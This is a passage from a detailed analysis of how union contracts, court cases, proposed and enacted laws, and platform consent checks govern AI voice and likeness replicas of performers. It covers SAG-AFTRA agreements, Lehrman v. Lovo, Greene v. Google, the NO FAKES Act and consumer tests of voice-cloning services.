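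SAG-AFTRA won its rules on replicas in film and television in 2023, after a strike that lasted months. The contract, *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), ran from November 2023 to June 2026. A studio owned any replica it made as part of an actor's job, for example by scanning the actor. But according to *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), the union's explanation for members, the studio could not use the replica without the actor's consent and, in most cases, further payment. The contract did not settle whether studios needed consent to train AI on performances. SAG-AFTRA told members that the courts were still considering that question and that the union could return to it later.

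### Consent for a yogurt commercial

SAG-AFTRA negotiated its current advertising contract with the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and their agencies. The contract runs from April 2025 to March 2028 (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). It defines a digital replica as a computer program, made from a performer's voice, image or performance, that can generate new performances. Its rules therefore cover the program itself as well as the commercials an advertiser makes with it.

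The contract explains consent through the example of a light yogurt commercial. An advertiser films an actor and later wants to use a replica in a second commercial to show the actor floating through the house. The advertiser must give the actor a "reasonably specific description" of that plan and get a signature, and must make reasonable efforts to do so 48 hours before filming. The actor's consent also covers a scene on a magic carpet, because that conveys the same lightness, but not a scene of the actor meditating on a mountain. The advertiser may change the color of the actor's shirt without asking again, but not the actor's hair color or accent.

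An actor's consent to future commercials covers only the same advertiser and product line. Production of those commercials must begin before the first commercial's period of use ends, normally about two years after filming. The advertiser must then delete the replica within 90 days and confirm the deletion in writing, unless the actor lets it keep the file. These terms are much stricter than the ones Scott Jacqmein accepted from TikTok, which let his avatar promote almost anything.

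Union agreements don't remove the pressure to consent for an actor who needs the work. If an advertiser first asks for consent on the day of filming and the actor refuses, the advertiser may end the job but must pay the actor for that day.

The rules also apply to new replicas made from old recordings. An advertiser that has signed the union contract and holds a vague 2005 agreement with an actor would need the actor's specific consent before cloning them for a commercial. The old agreement's financial terms would not change automatically. The NO FAKES Act would do less for that actor, because it would not apply to the old agreement.

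According to SAG-AFTRA's contract summary (2025), an advertiser may not use performances recorded under the contract to train generative AI, or let anyone else do so, without the union's consent, even if the actor agrees.

### What a replica performance costs

An actor who films a commercial in person earns at least one session fee. If a replica gives the performance instead, the actor earns 1.5 session fees for each commercial. The session fee for an on-camera performer is currently $855.20, according to a rate sheet from XR, a company that handles payments for advertisers. The advertisers' chief negotiator confirms in a bulletin, *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract & Audio Commercials Contract Rate Sheets* (Marcus, 2026), that the current rates apply to new commercials made between April 1, 2026 and March 31, 2027.

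The session payment for a replica is therefore 1.5 × $855.20, or $1,282.80. The advertiser also pays for showing the commercial, as it would if the actor had performed in person, but can count one session fee towards that cost. The table shows how to calculate the minimum for a year on streaming services.

| Payment | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5 session fees | $1,282.80 |
| One year's use on streaming services | $10,000.00 |
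| Session fee counted towards use | −$855.20 |
| Pension and health contributions at 23.5% | $2,450.49 |
| **Total** | **$12,878.09** |

For some campaigns, advertisers also have to pay holding fees to keep the right to use a commercial. Advertisers that authorize the Joint Policy Committee to bargain for them pay a lower contribution rate of 19.95%.

The actor earns $427.60 more in session pay from the replica than from filming. That extra pay is unlikely to deter advertisers, because skipping a day's filming can save them much more on crew, travel and studio hire. The minimum matters more because it limits how cheaply an advertiser can buy a replica. A single commercial costs nearly $12,900, about thirteen times what Adam Coy received for a year's use of his face and voice.

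A high minimum fee could make unlicensed copying more tempting. In the earlier example, an advertiser was better off buying an 8,000 licence once the chance of getting caught copying passed 19.8%. If the licence cost 12,878 and nothing else changed, that threshold would rise to 29.6%.

An advertiser that has signed the contract is unusually likely to be caught if it uses an unlicensed replica. The union can demand to inspect its records, and an actor can request a copy of any commercial that uses their replica. The union and the Joint Policy Committee have also agreed to seek funding for an automated service that would track where commercials run. Most national advertisers could not hide an unlicensed replica of a working actor for long, since commercials are meant to be widely seen.

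### Charging for invented actors

Advertisers could try to avoid these costs by inventing a face, as many Chinese microdrama producers do. The commercials contract forbids advertisers from using a synthetic performer mainly to save money. Those that do must pay the union's benefit plans what a human would have earned in the role.

An advertiser with another reason to use a synthetic performer still has to pay. If the commercial also features at least one human lead on camera, the advertiser owes the benefit plans 1.5 session fees, contributions based on those fees, and the usual payments for showing the commercial. This costs about as much as using a replica, though the money goes to the plans rather than to a particular actor. The advertiser therefore saves little by avoiding a licence.

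The contract sets no contribution amount for a commercial with only synthetic performers. The union and the advertiser must negotiate one, so an advertiser that replaces every actor might pay less than one that replaces only some.

The contract also requires advertisers to get an actor's consent and pay at least one session fee if they put the actor's name, photograph or recording into a prompt to create a synthetic performer. Right of publicity law might not help the actor in this case, because viewers may not recognize anyone in the result.

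### Video games and payment by the line

SAG-AFTRA struck major game companies in July 2024 and suspended the strike nearly a year later, after reaching a deal that included AI protections. The agreement lasts until October 2028. It treats a replica made mainly from an actor's union game work as an extension of that work, according to Technology Law's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a law firm's guide to the full text. The employer needs written consent based on a specific description, and for most future games it can't ask for that consent when it first hires the actor.

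An actor earns one session fee for every 300 lines generated with their voice replica, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025). A line is about ten words or a single sound, such as a monster noise. For 900 generated lines, or about 9,000 words, the actor would earn three session fees. The owner of an ElevenLabs Library voice would earn about $1.62 for the same number of words at the default rate.

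Some games use an actor's replica to generate speech during play, so that players can talk with a character. The minimum pay for this is 7.5 times the usual scale, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. An actor can normally suspend consent during a strike, but not for a replica that is already generating live speech in a game.

Employers must also report, within 90 days of a game's release, which characters used a replica and how they calculated the pay. This requirement could help in cases like one Sharma and colleagues heard about, where developers synthesized an actor's voice without seeing the clause that prohibited it. An honest report would have revealed the copying, and preparing it might have led someone to check the contract first.

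Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA’s New Video Game Agreement* (2025), a law firm's guide for producers, notes that the agreement's rules on replicas apply only if the result is "objectively identifiable" as the performer, a phrase the agreement does not clearly define. A studio could clone a little-known actor, alter the voice and argue that the rules don't apply because nobody would recognize it.

The other gap concerns replicas made from recordings outside the union's game work, such as a podcast interview. A studio normally needs the actor's consent to use one, but not if it gets the replica from a licensing platform that the actor has already authorized. The studio and the actor or platform can then agree on any price, except for live speech. This makes the platform's replica quick to license and possibly much cheaper than the union minimum, the combination most likely to attract a studio that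 might otherwise copy without permission. It also lets studios pay union actors less.

### Deals with voice companies

SAG-AFTRA also tried to bring voice marketplaces under union terms. In January 2024 it reached an agreement with Replica Studios, which made AI voices for games, so that members could license voice clones to the company. Some well-known voice actors objected. SAG-AFTRA replied in a letter to members that the deal contained the same protections it was then seeking from the game companies, and matched or exceeded the AI terms for film and television. Later that year it reached agreements with Narrativ, which connects advertisers with actors willing to license their voices for audio commercials, and Ethovox, which wanted recordings to train a general voice model.

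The union agreements let actors sell the use of their voices with some protection. But they do not directly constrain companies that copy voices without asking, because a company that negotiates with a union has already decided to ask permission.

The union's best-known complaint about a replica also involved a company that had permission. In May 2025 Epic Games added a Darth Vader character to its online game *Fortnite* that talked with players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died the year before, and his family had approved the replica. SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labor practice charge against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary, accusing it of replacing union work without giving notice or bargaining.

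The union filed the charge to defend the work of its members, including actors who had matched Vader's voice in earlier games. It did not dispute the family's consent. The licensed replica of Jones's voice may have replaced human soundalikes, so it belongs with the other licences that threaten paid work without reducing unauthorized copying.

### The 2026 film and television agreement

The current agreement with the film and television studios runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030. Screen Daily reports that 91.4% of voting members approved it, on a turnout of 19.3%. The table uses the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) to compare some of the agreement's AI terms with the earlier rules.

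| Subject | 2023 agreement | 2026 agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replica made from a film's own footage, without a scan | Protection not spelled out | Same protection as a replica made from a scan |
| Replica that the producer did not make | Consent needed, pay negotiable | Consent needed, at least a day performer's rate, and residuals where a live actor would get them |
| Using a replica to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming begins on or after July 1, 2027 |
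| Selling performances to an outside company to train a public AI system | Left to the courts | Notice to the union and, if it asks, a discussion |

Under the terms in the second row, a film or television studio that gets an actor's replica from a marketplace must now pay at least what the actor would earn for a day's work. This closes the price gap that remains in video games. The terms in the fourth row protect actors less than the commercials contract does, because a studio can sell performances for training without the union's consent.

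The new agreement also limits how studios edit performances. Under the 2023 rules, a studio could use a replica to alter a performance without new consent if the change stayed within how the work was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". That wording might have let a studio write new lines after filming and argue that they were scripted. Now a script counts only if the actor had received it by the last day of performing the scene.

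Producers need a business reason before they ask to scan an actor, but they don't automatically have to disclose that reason. They may not use replicas during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. A producer that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same rules, including arbitration.

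### Steering studios towards replicas

The agreement's most unusual term concerns synthetic performers such as Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress whose appearance in 2025 alarmed many human actors. Studios say they don't intend to use one in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production.

A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must notify the union and bargain. The producer must also show that the performer would add significant value over both a live actor and a digital replica of an actor. If the producer breaks these terms, the union can take the case to arbitration, and damages can exceed what a human would have earned in the role.

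Suppose a human actor would have earned $10,000 and the union catches half of all violations. If an arbitrator could award only the lost pay, breaking the rule would cost a studio $5,000 on average, half of what it saved by not hiring the actor. An award of $20,000 would raise the average cost to $10,000, and the studio would save nothing. The union's power to seek more than lost pay matters even if it catches most violations, though arbitrators will decide how much more to award.

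The union had been expected to ask for a payment on every synthetic performer, similar to the one in the commercials contract. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios would not accept this so-called Tilly Tax while their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The agreed process could still burden producers, who would have to fit bargaining and possible arbitration into their filming schedules. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects this to take about a month.

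The two sides did not define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland argues that this uncertainty will deter studios because they can't know how an arbitrator will rule. Critics inside the union think the phrase is too vague and expect studios to test its limits, according to RedShark News' *No more strikes?*. The union also gave up the ability to strike over AI until 2030, so if the critics are right, it will have to rely on arbitrators.

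The vague phrase should favor the union on a tightly scheduled production, where even a short delay is expensive. A studio that plans a film years ahead can start the process early and may risk arbitration to find out what the phrase allows.

Studios will find it harder to justify a synthetic performer when the alternative is a replica. Crabtree-Ireland said producers often defend synthetic performers by citing stunts that are too dangerous or physically impossible for a human. A replica of a stunt performer could appear in the same scene. He sees "very little distinction" between what the two technologies can do, so a producer will struggle to show that a synthetic performer adds much beyond what a replica offers. The clearest exception may be a character who is supposed to be artificial.

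The test could lead studios to license more replicas, since each would come with an actor's consent and pay. But the studio would otherwise have invented a face, so the licence wouldn't prevent an unauthorized copy. If the test led to 500 additional licences, none of which replaced unauthorized copying, and the spillover rate was 0.01 unauthorized uses per licence, there would be five more unauthorized uses. The test protects actors' jobs and control over their likenesses, as the union intended, but does little to reduce unauthorized copying.

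### Employers the union can reach

Union contracts are easiest to enforce against identifiable companies that plan to make more projects. A studio needs union actors for its next film, so it has reasons beyond a single award to obey an arbitrator. The contracts give the union no similar leverage over fans or scammers, who never signed them. Partly for that reason, performers' unions also want legislation, as Equity's open letter in Britain shows.

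Film studios and national advertisers must already satisfy insurers and distributors, so the contracts probably matter most for less famous performers whose recordings an employer already holds. A game company that wants a few corrected lines can clone the actor's voice from its own files in minutes, and under an older contract it might have thought this was allowed. The current agreement requires consent and sets a price. If the company pays, the licence directly replaces an unauthorized use. The displacement rate for such cases could be high, though they are a small part of all imitation.

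The contracts are weaker in some of the areas where AI production is growing fastest. If a major studio starts making microdramas regularly, the 2026 agreement lets the union ask to discuss terms, but it doesn't guarantee any. If the talks fail, the union can publish recommendations for actors who negotiate alone. For now, studios that make microdramas come under older rules for online productions, which leave rates negotiable. Producers outside the union system don't have to follow these rules.

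SAG-AFTRA's rules also forbid members to let anyone use their replicas in work that no union contract covers. A shop owner who wants a union actor's voice in one online advertisement must therefore bring the production under a union contract, with its minimum fees and paperwork, rather than just agree on a low price with the actor. Most small advertisers would probably choose a non-union voice or an invented one, but anyone set on a particular union actor would have one more reason to clone the voice without permission.

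## What lawsuits and statutes have done to unlicensed cloning

When someone who never signed a union contract clones a performer's voice or face, the performer has to sue, usually under state law. Famous people have won large sums from rich companies in such suits. Courts are only now working out how far the law protects ordinary voice actors, and whether it matters that a machine imitates them.

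### Singers who sounded like someone else

In the mid-1980s the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing in a Ford commercial, but her agent refused. The agency already had permission to use the song, so it hired one of Midler's former backup singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Copyright law didn't support a claim by Midler, because nobody had copied a recording and the law doesn't forbid imitating a voice. But in 1988 an appeals court held that a seller commits a tort under California law by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

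Under that test, a singer who happens to sound like Midler isn't liable because the resemblance isn't deliberate, and a fan who does an impression at a party isn't liable because the fan isn't selling anything. The test also doesn't protect a voice actor the public has never heard of, however exact the copy.

Tom Waits relied on the same rule to sue Frito-Lay, which had advertised Doritos on the radio with a singer who imitated his rasp. A jury awarded him $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages, and the appeals court upheld both in 1992. Only $100,000 of the compensation was for the market value of his singing, so the total was almost 24 times the price of hiring him. If courts reliably awarded that multiple, the advertiser in the earlier example would do better to buy the 8,000 licence once the chance of getting caught passed about 5%.

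But Midler had turned the job down, and Waits refused on principle to do commercials, so a licensing marketplace could not have prevented either imitation. Fear of a lawsuit might have prevented them by leading the agencies to choose a different sort of voice.

### Two voices from Fiverr

In 2019 and 2020, working voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage each got a job through the freelance marketplace Fiverr from people who turned out to work for Lovo, an AI voice-over company. According to *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc*, the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the lawsuit that followed, Lovo allegedly used the recordings to build voice clones and sold them to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

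Lehrman and Sage had both asked what their recordings were for. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet quotes the answers in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*. Lehrman asked for a guarantee and was told that Lovo wanted his voice only for internal, academic research. Sage was told that hers were "test scripts for radio ads" that nobody outside the company would use. Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400. The actors say they discovered the clones after hearing a podcast with an AI narrator that sounded identical to Lehrman.

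In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the case. A judge at that stage assumes the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling settles which legal arguments can work but does not establish what Lovo did.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of contract | Continues | The Fiverr messages could amount to a contract that limited how Lovo used the recordings |
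| New York right of publicity | Continues | A clone represents a recognizable person, whatever name the seller gives it |
| New York consumer protection law | Continues | Lovo allegedly promised customers commercial rights it didn't have |
| Copyright, for playing Sage's real recording to investors and on YouTube | Continues | This went beyond the rights Lovo had bought |
| Copyright, for training the AI model | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The actors had not explained how training infringed their rights |
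| Copyright, for the clones' speech | Dismissed | Copyright protects a recording from duplication, not a voice from imitation |
| Federal trademark and false advertising | Dismissed | The voices were the product for sale, not a sign of who made it, and false claims about licensing don't count as false advertising |
| Fraud, unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | These repeated other claims or gave way to them |

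The right of publicity claim matters most to other performers, because Lehrman and Sage did not need to be famous to bring it. Lovo argued that New York had protected only dead people against digital replicas. Oetken disagreed and said that letting companies escape liability by inventing a name for a voice would open a massive loophole. The claim may still not be worth much money, because New York's law covers only uses in advertising and trade, and Tushnet wonders how much of the actors' loss came from Lovo's advertising rather than from the product.

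Lovo's subscribers don't fit the usual picture of a buyer choosing between a licence and an illicit copy, because they paid for voices that supposedly came with full commercial rights. Oetken noted that they could be liable under New York law. In his view, Lovo was able to take the actors' customers only because it claimed to offer something legal. If so, these customers already wanted a cheap, convenient licence and believed they had one. A rival marketplace with genuine licences could have won them over only if they could tell its licences from Lovo's.

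Lovo could easily have bought wider rights. Under Fiverr's standard terms, a buyer of voice recordings gets basic rights and can pay extra for a commercial or broadcast package. Lovo bought neither. Fiverr probably didn't write those packages with cloning in mind, but Lovo was already in contact with the actors and could have asked them for permission.

### Copiers who can't pay

The actors may never collect anything, because Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. Oetken paused the case on May 28, 2026, before a hearing on a further motion to dismiss scheduled for June 16. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo listed $245,224 in assets and $17,788 in liabilities.

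That leaves about $227,000, minus the cost of the bankruptcy, for anyone who wins a judgment. Lehrman and Sage had asked to represent a class of other voice actors. If 100 actors split the money equally, each would get less than $2,300.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A penalty deters a copier only up to the amount the copier can pay, which was 10,000 in the earlier example.

The problem gets worse when one company copies many people. Suppose each actor could win $25,000 from a company with Lovo's $227,000. Nine awards would use up nearly all of it, so cloning a hundred more actors would add almost nothing to what the company could lose.

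Start-ups have a particular reason to risk unlicensed cloning. If the product succeeds, the company can afford to settle with the people it copied, and if it fails, it will have little money for them to recover. There is no evidence that Lovo's managers reasoned this way, and the company may have failed for reasons unrelated to the lawsuit.

Courts can also order a company to stop selling a clone, which works even if the company has little money, as long as the clone is still on its servers. Otherwise, the law has to make someone with money, such as a platform, share the liability, or require companies that sell clones to carry insurance.

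### A hired actor and a radio host

David Greene, who hosted the US public radio news programme *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade, sued Google in a California state court in January 2026. Google's research tool NotebookLM had begun turning users' documents into podcast conversations between two AI hosts in September 2024, and journalists and listeners told Greene that the male host sounded like him. Google can pay any likely judgment, but the dispute is about whether it copied his voice at all.

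Google called the allegations baseless. A spokesperson said the voice was based on a professional actor Google had hired and paid, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Greene's main technical evidence comes from a company that sells voice-recognition software. According to Greene's *Complaint* (2026), the company compared recordings of his programmes with the AI host and reported 53% to 60% confidence that Google had trained the model on his voice, on a scale from −100% to 100%. The company considers anything over 50% relatively high. It also found little or no similarity between the host and other presenters from the same network, which counts against the idea that the AI had merely picked up a public-radio style.

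This is suggestive, but many American men with broadcasting experience might score above 50%, and testing a few network colleagues can't show how many would. The best test would be to run the same software on the actor Google hired. If he matched the AI host far better than Greene did, Google's explanation would be hard to doubt.

Greene has also prepared for that result by arguing that Google deliberately made the host sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used". Under the Midler rule, this could be enough. Midler's imitator had agreed to sing and was paid, but she could give permission only for her own voice. Likewise, the actor's consent lets Google use the actor's voice but doesn't settle whether Google set out to imitate Greene. A casting brief that asked for someone like Greene would help his case a great deal. If Google chose the actor for other reasons and the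 similarity was a coincidence, Greene would probably lose.

Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, makes a similar distinction. According to PC Gamer, he told The Washington Post that Greene might win if a jury found the voice was fully his, but might not if it was an "archetypal anchorperson's tone and delivery" that the system had learned from a large dataset.

If Google trained the host on Greene's recordings, the host is an unauthorized imitation. If Google used only the actor's recordings, the host is a licensed replica of the actor and at most a soundalike of Greene.

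The courts have not ruled on any of this yet. Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene was really complaining about copied sound recordings and that federal copyright law overrode his state claims, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). Judge Charles Breyer sent the case back to state court on July 23, 2026, according to Vondran (2026), in *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court*. Breyer reasoned that Greene objected to what NotebookLM produces, not to what went into it, and that nobody can own a copyright in a voice. Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* quotes him as calling the claims "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor". He did not rule on Google's separate request to dismiss them.

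Copyright law can still defeat a right of publicity claim by someone who consented to only some uses of their likeness. Five days after Breyer's ruling, another federal court in California decided the case of Delacruz, a model who had posed for a swimwear campaign. She said she had allowed the pictures only on social media, but the company also put them on billboards. The court held that copyright law overrode her claim because she had consented to the original advertising work. Tushnet disagrees with the result in *Court finds ROP claim preempted where model initially consented to being in ad* (2026).

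The Delacruz case resembles what happened to Scott Jacqmein, whose TikTok avatar ended up in a YouTube advertisement, although Delacruz did not involve AI. If other judges follow the decision, a performer in Jacqmein's position might have to rely on a contract, and the advertiser who moved the video to YouTube may never have signed one with him.

Greene's case also matters to buyers of licensed voices. If an advertiser uploads a film star's interview to ElevenLabs' search for similar voices and uses the closest match in a commercial, the advertiser has created good evidence that the imitation was deliberate. A licence from the owner of the matching voice would not protect the advertiser if the star sued.

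In 2024 two audiobook narrators, Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, sued ElevenLabs, alleging that it had built two of its stock voices from their recordings. In May 2026 more plaintiffs filed suit in Illinois against Google, Meta, ElevenLabs and other companies.

### What the NO FAKES Act would add

The Senate's bill would give everyone a right that now depends on fame or on the state where they live. It covers highly realistic, computer-generated representations that are readily identifiable as a particular person. A claim would not require an advertisement or proof that the person's voice has commercial value. Under the text the U.S. Senate committee approved, a person violates the right by making an unauthorized replica available to the public, so someone who makes a clip and keeps it private probably does not violate the right.

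The bill also covers products designed mainly to copy a specific person without permission. A downloadable model of one actress would probably be covered. General cloning services have many other uses, so they would not be covered unless they advertised themselves for that kind of copying.

Under the bill, copiers would be liable only if they knew the replica was unauthorized or deliberately avoided finding out. Lovo's subscribers would probably not be liable because they thought they had bought the rights, although New York's law would still apply to them. Labelling a clip as AI-generated would not be a defence.

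The bill's limits on licences, such as the ten-year maximum for living adults, would constrain companies that license likenesses from performers rather than those that clone performers without a licence. The bill would also prevent creditors from seizing a living person's rights in a bankruptcy.

It sets minimum damages for each work that contains an unauthorized replica.

| Who is liable | Minimum damages |
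| --- | --- |
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that isn't an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that tried in good faith to follow the removal rules | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

The person copied could instead claim their actual losses plus the copier's profits, if those came to more than the minimum. Courts could add punitive damages for deliberate violations and would have to make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's legal fees. The fees could matter more than the minimum, because few lawyers would take a case over a $400 recording like Sage's if she had to pay them out of what she won.

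For the advertiser in the earlier example, the avoided licence fee of 8,000 and the profit of 19,900 would total 27,900. Without punitive damages or legal fees, the licence would be the better choice only if the chance of getting caught exceeded about 35%. Waits's award was a much stronger deterrent.

The bill could make hobbyists liable for millions of dollars. The most prolific uploader that Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai had shared 975 models of real people. If that person distributed them all after the bill became law, and each counted as a separate product, the minimum penalty would be $4,875,000. Almost no hobbyist could pay that much, so most of the penalty would add no deterrence.

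Under the bill, a person who has sent a platform a valid complaint could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify an anonymous uploader. The platform would have to hand over only what it knew, which might be a throwaway email address.

This bill excuses a purely coincidental resemblance only when the person resembled is not publicly recognized or has a voice or likeness with no commercial value, so a well-known broadcaster like Greene would fall outside the exception. A company that hired an actor in good faith might be liable if it kept using the voice after learning that listeners took it for somebody famous. This would protect people like Greene better than the Midler rule does, but it would disadvantage actors who naturally sound like a celebrity.

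### The free-speech objection

Some senators were already worried about the bill's effect on legitimate speech when the Judiciary Committee approved it on June 18, 2026. Donaldson notes that they agreed to keep working on the text with the sponsors.

On September 30 Senator Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but lets any one senator block the bill. Ted Cruz blocked it, although he had voted for it in committee. He asked whether it might outlaw the AI images that President Trump shares online, or satire from sites such as *The Onion*. Blackburn replied, according to Raw Story, that the bill would not threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Her co-sponsor Chris Coons called it the "most baked, ready-to-go" AI bill in Congress.

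The sponsors can point to the bill's exceptions for replicas in news reports, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, and for uses too brief to matter. A documentary or biographical film may portray a real person, with some fiction, as long as it doesn't give the false impression that the person took part. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit material.

A satirist could therefore expect to win in court. The more practical worry is that a video site would remove the satire before a court ever considered it. The site earns almost nothing from any one clip and could owe $25,000 or more for leaving up the wrong one, so it has a strong incentive to delete a clip after a complaint without deciding whether it is "bona fide" satire.

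Earlier versions of the NO FAKES Act gave someone who posted a clip no formal way to object to its removal. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes a counter-notice procedure added in 2026 after open-internet groups complained. The poster can send a counter-notice, and the site may then restore the clip after waiting at least 14 days, unless the complainant sues. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in a notice or counter-notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the bill's exceptions in good faith counts as a misrepresentation. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office presents the procedure as better protection for free speech.

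It is an improvement, but it favors the person complaining. A complaint requires only an electronic signature and a good-faith belief, while a poster who replies must have a notary witness the signature, give a name, address and telephone number, and accept being sued in federal court. A newspaper would probably do all that, but someone who jokes about a senator from an anonymous account probably would not. Even if the poster does reply, a clip about this week's news has lost most of its point after 14 days. Congress could meet much of the objection by making it as easy to reply as to complain.

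The bill has little time left, because the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then dies. The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up its version by late June, and Cruz's objection still stood in early December. According to Manatt, the proposal has now come up four times in about three years.

### States and other countries

Some states have already passed laws. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice, whether real or simulated. This removes the doubt Midler faced in California, where the appeals court read the publicity statute as covering her actual voice but not an imitation, and let her win only under judge-made law. Greene has sued under both that statute and judge-made law. Tennessee also allows claims against anyone who offers a tool whose main purpose is to copy a particular person without permission,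 and lets record companies sue on behalf of their artists.

California has concentrated on performers' contracts and on replicas of dead celebrities. A law in force since January 2025 voids some contract terms that let a company use a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person. A term is void if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. The law might have helped the voice-assistant actor who permanently signed away his voice without a lawyer. Another California law sets minimum damages of $10,000 for using a dead celebrity's replica in a film or recording without permission. The federal bill would leave both states' laws in place because it overrides only claims created after January 2, 2025.

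In 2025, Denmark's government published a draft bill that would use copyright law to protect everyone's face and voice against realistic digital imitations, with exceptions for satire and parody. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. Rothman's warning about treating likenesses like copyrighted works also applies to this bill.

British performers have no such right. A celebrity can sue over a false endorsement under the law of "passing off", but must prove that the public was misled. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won such a case against a radio station that had doctored a photograph of him. In 2003 the Court of Appeal set his damages at £25,000 because that was the least he would have charged for an endorsement. Advertisers have little reason to ask first if the damages are no higher than the fee. An unknown actor whose cloned voice misleads nobody about an endorsement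 has no claim under this law. Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and the other signatories of Equity's November 2026 letter want "personality rights" to fill this gap.

### Who has changed their behaviour

Large companies do respond to the threat of a lawsuit. In 2023, OpenAI asked Scarlett Johansson to lend her voice to ChatGPT, and she declined. The next year it demonstrated a voice called Sky, which many listeners thought sounded like her. OpenAI said it had hired a different actress, who was using her natural voice, but it withdrew Sky soon after Johansson's lawyers wrote to it, before any court had ruled. The company had good reason to avoid a court case, given the Midler precedent and its earlier request to Johansson.

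Google's defence fits the same pattern. If its account is right, it hired an actor for a voice that it could have assembled from years of public broadcasts. We can't tell whether it did so for fear of the law, since studio recordings are also cleaner. In both cases the company paid an actor the public didn't know. A legal threat can stop a company from cloning a star, but the star may still earn nothing, because an unknown voice is cheaper and usually good enough.

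The evidence on whether legal action deters smaller companies is thin and mixed. Lovo has little business left, and other start-ups may have noticed that its customers could be liable too. But they may also have noticed that two actors with written promises spent two years in court and then had to wait on a bankruptcy trustee.

There is no sign that lawsuits or statutes have changed what hobbyists and criminals do. The lawsuits have all named companies. Nobody appears to have counted unlicensed clones in Tennessee before and after the ELVIS Act took effect, and such a count would be hard to interpret because people there can download models made in other countries. The nearest thing to a trend is discouraging, since a surge in models of real people began in August 2024, following Flux's release and a month after the Act took effect.

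Legislators have had more success in defining what scammers and abusers do wrong than in holding them accountable. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate imagery, including AI-made images. Unlike damages, a prison sentence can deter someone who has no money to lose, but prosecutors still have to identify that person.

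## How platforms check consent, find clones and remove them

A cloning company can refuse to make a clone, and a video site can remove one, without knowing who is responsible for it. A court has to know that before it can punish anyone. In the earlier model of a buyer's choice, a refusal makes copying without a licence harder, and a quick removal makes the copy less valuable.

### A ticked box or a live reading

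In a test released in March 2025, the US consumer organization Consumer Reports concluded that four of six voice-cloning services failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning (*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*). The testers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew (2025). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice.

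The other two services required a recording. Resemble AI asked for live speech, but NBC Miami reports that the testers got past this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript asked the customer to record a set statement of consent. NBC Miami calls this somewhat effective, since an impostor would first have to clone the voice on another service and make the clone read the statement. But four of the six services would have made that clone for anyone who ticked a box.

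Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the sample was small, that the testers relied partly on companies' own reports, and that some companies did not reply. Having to tick a consent box does not stop a customer who is willing to lie, but it leaves a record that they claimed to have permission, which could help the person copied if that person later sues.

*Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, stricter check in PatientDesk AI's Turkish speech system, which offers instant and professional clones. Before the system makes a professional clone, the voice's owner has to read a sentence aloud in a web browser. The system picks the sentence at random from about three million possibilities, and it expires after 15 minutes. One program checks the words, and another scores how closely the voice matches the uploaded recordings, with any score below 0.45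 failing. The trick that beat Resemble AI wouldn't work here, because a cheat is very unlikely to have an old recording of the right sentence.

Saygili and colleagues tested the voice match on recordings of 13 people. It wrongly accepted 0.45% (11) of the 2,460 pairs of recordings from different people and wrongly rejected 0.5% of the 84 pairs from the same person. The 0.5% is presumably an estimate rather than a count, because it amounts to less than one pair. The test also did not include impostors who had chosen a target with a similar voice.

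A clone threatens this check more than a human impostor does. Alania-2's instant clones score about 0.65 for similarity to their speakers, well above the pass mark, so a thief could try to use one to read the test sentence. The company's system refuses to generate any sentence currently in use as a test, but it can't stop another service from generating it.

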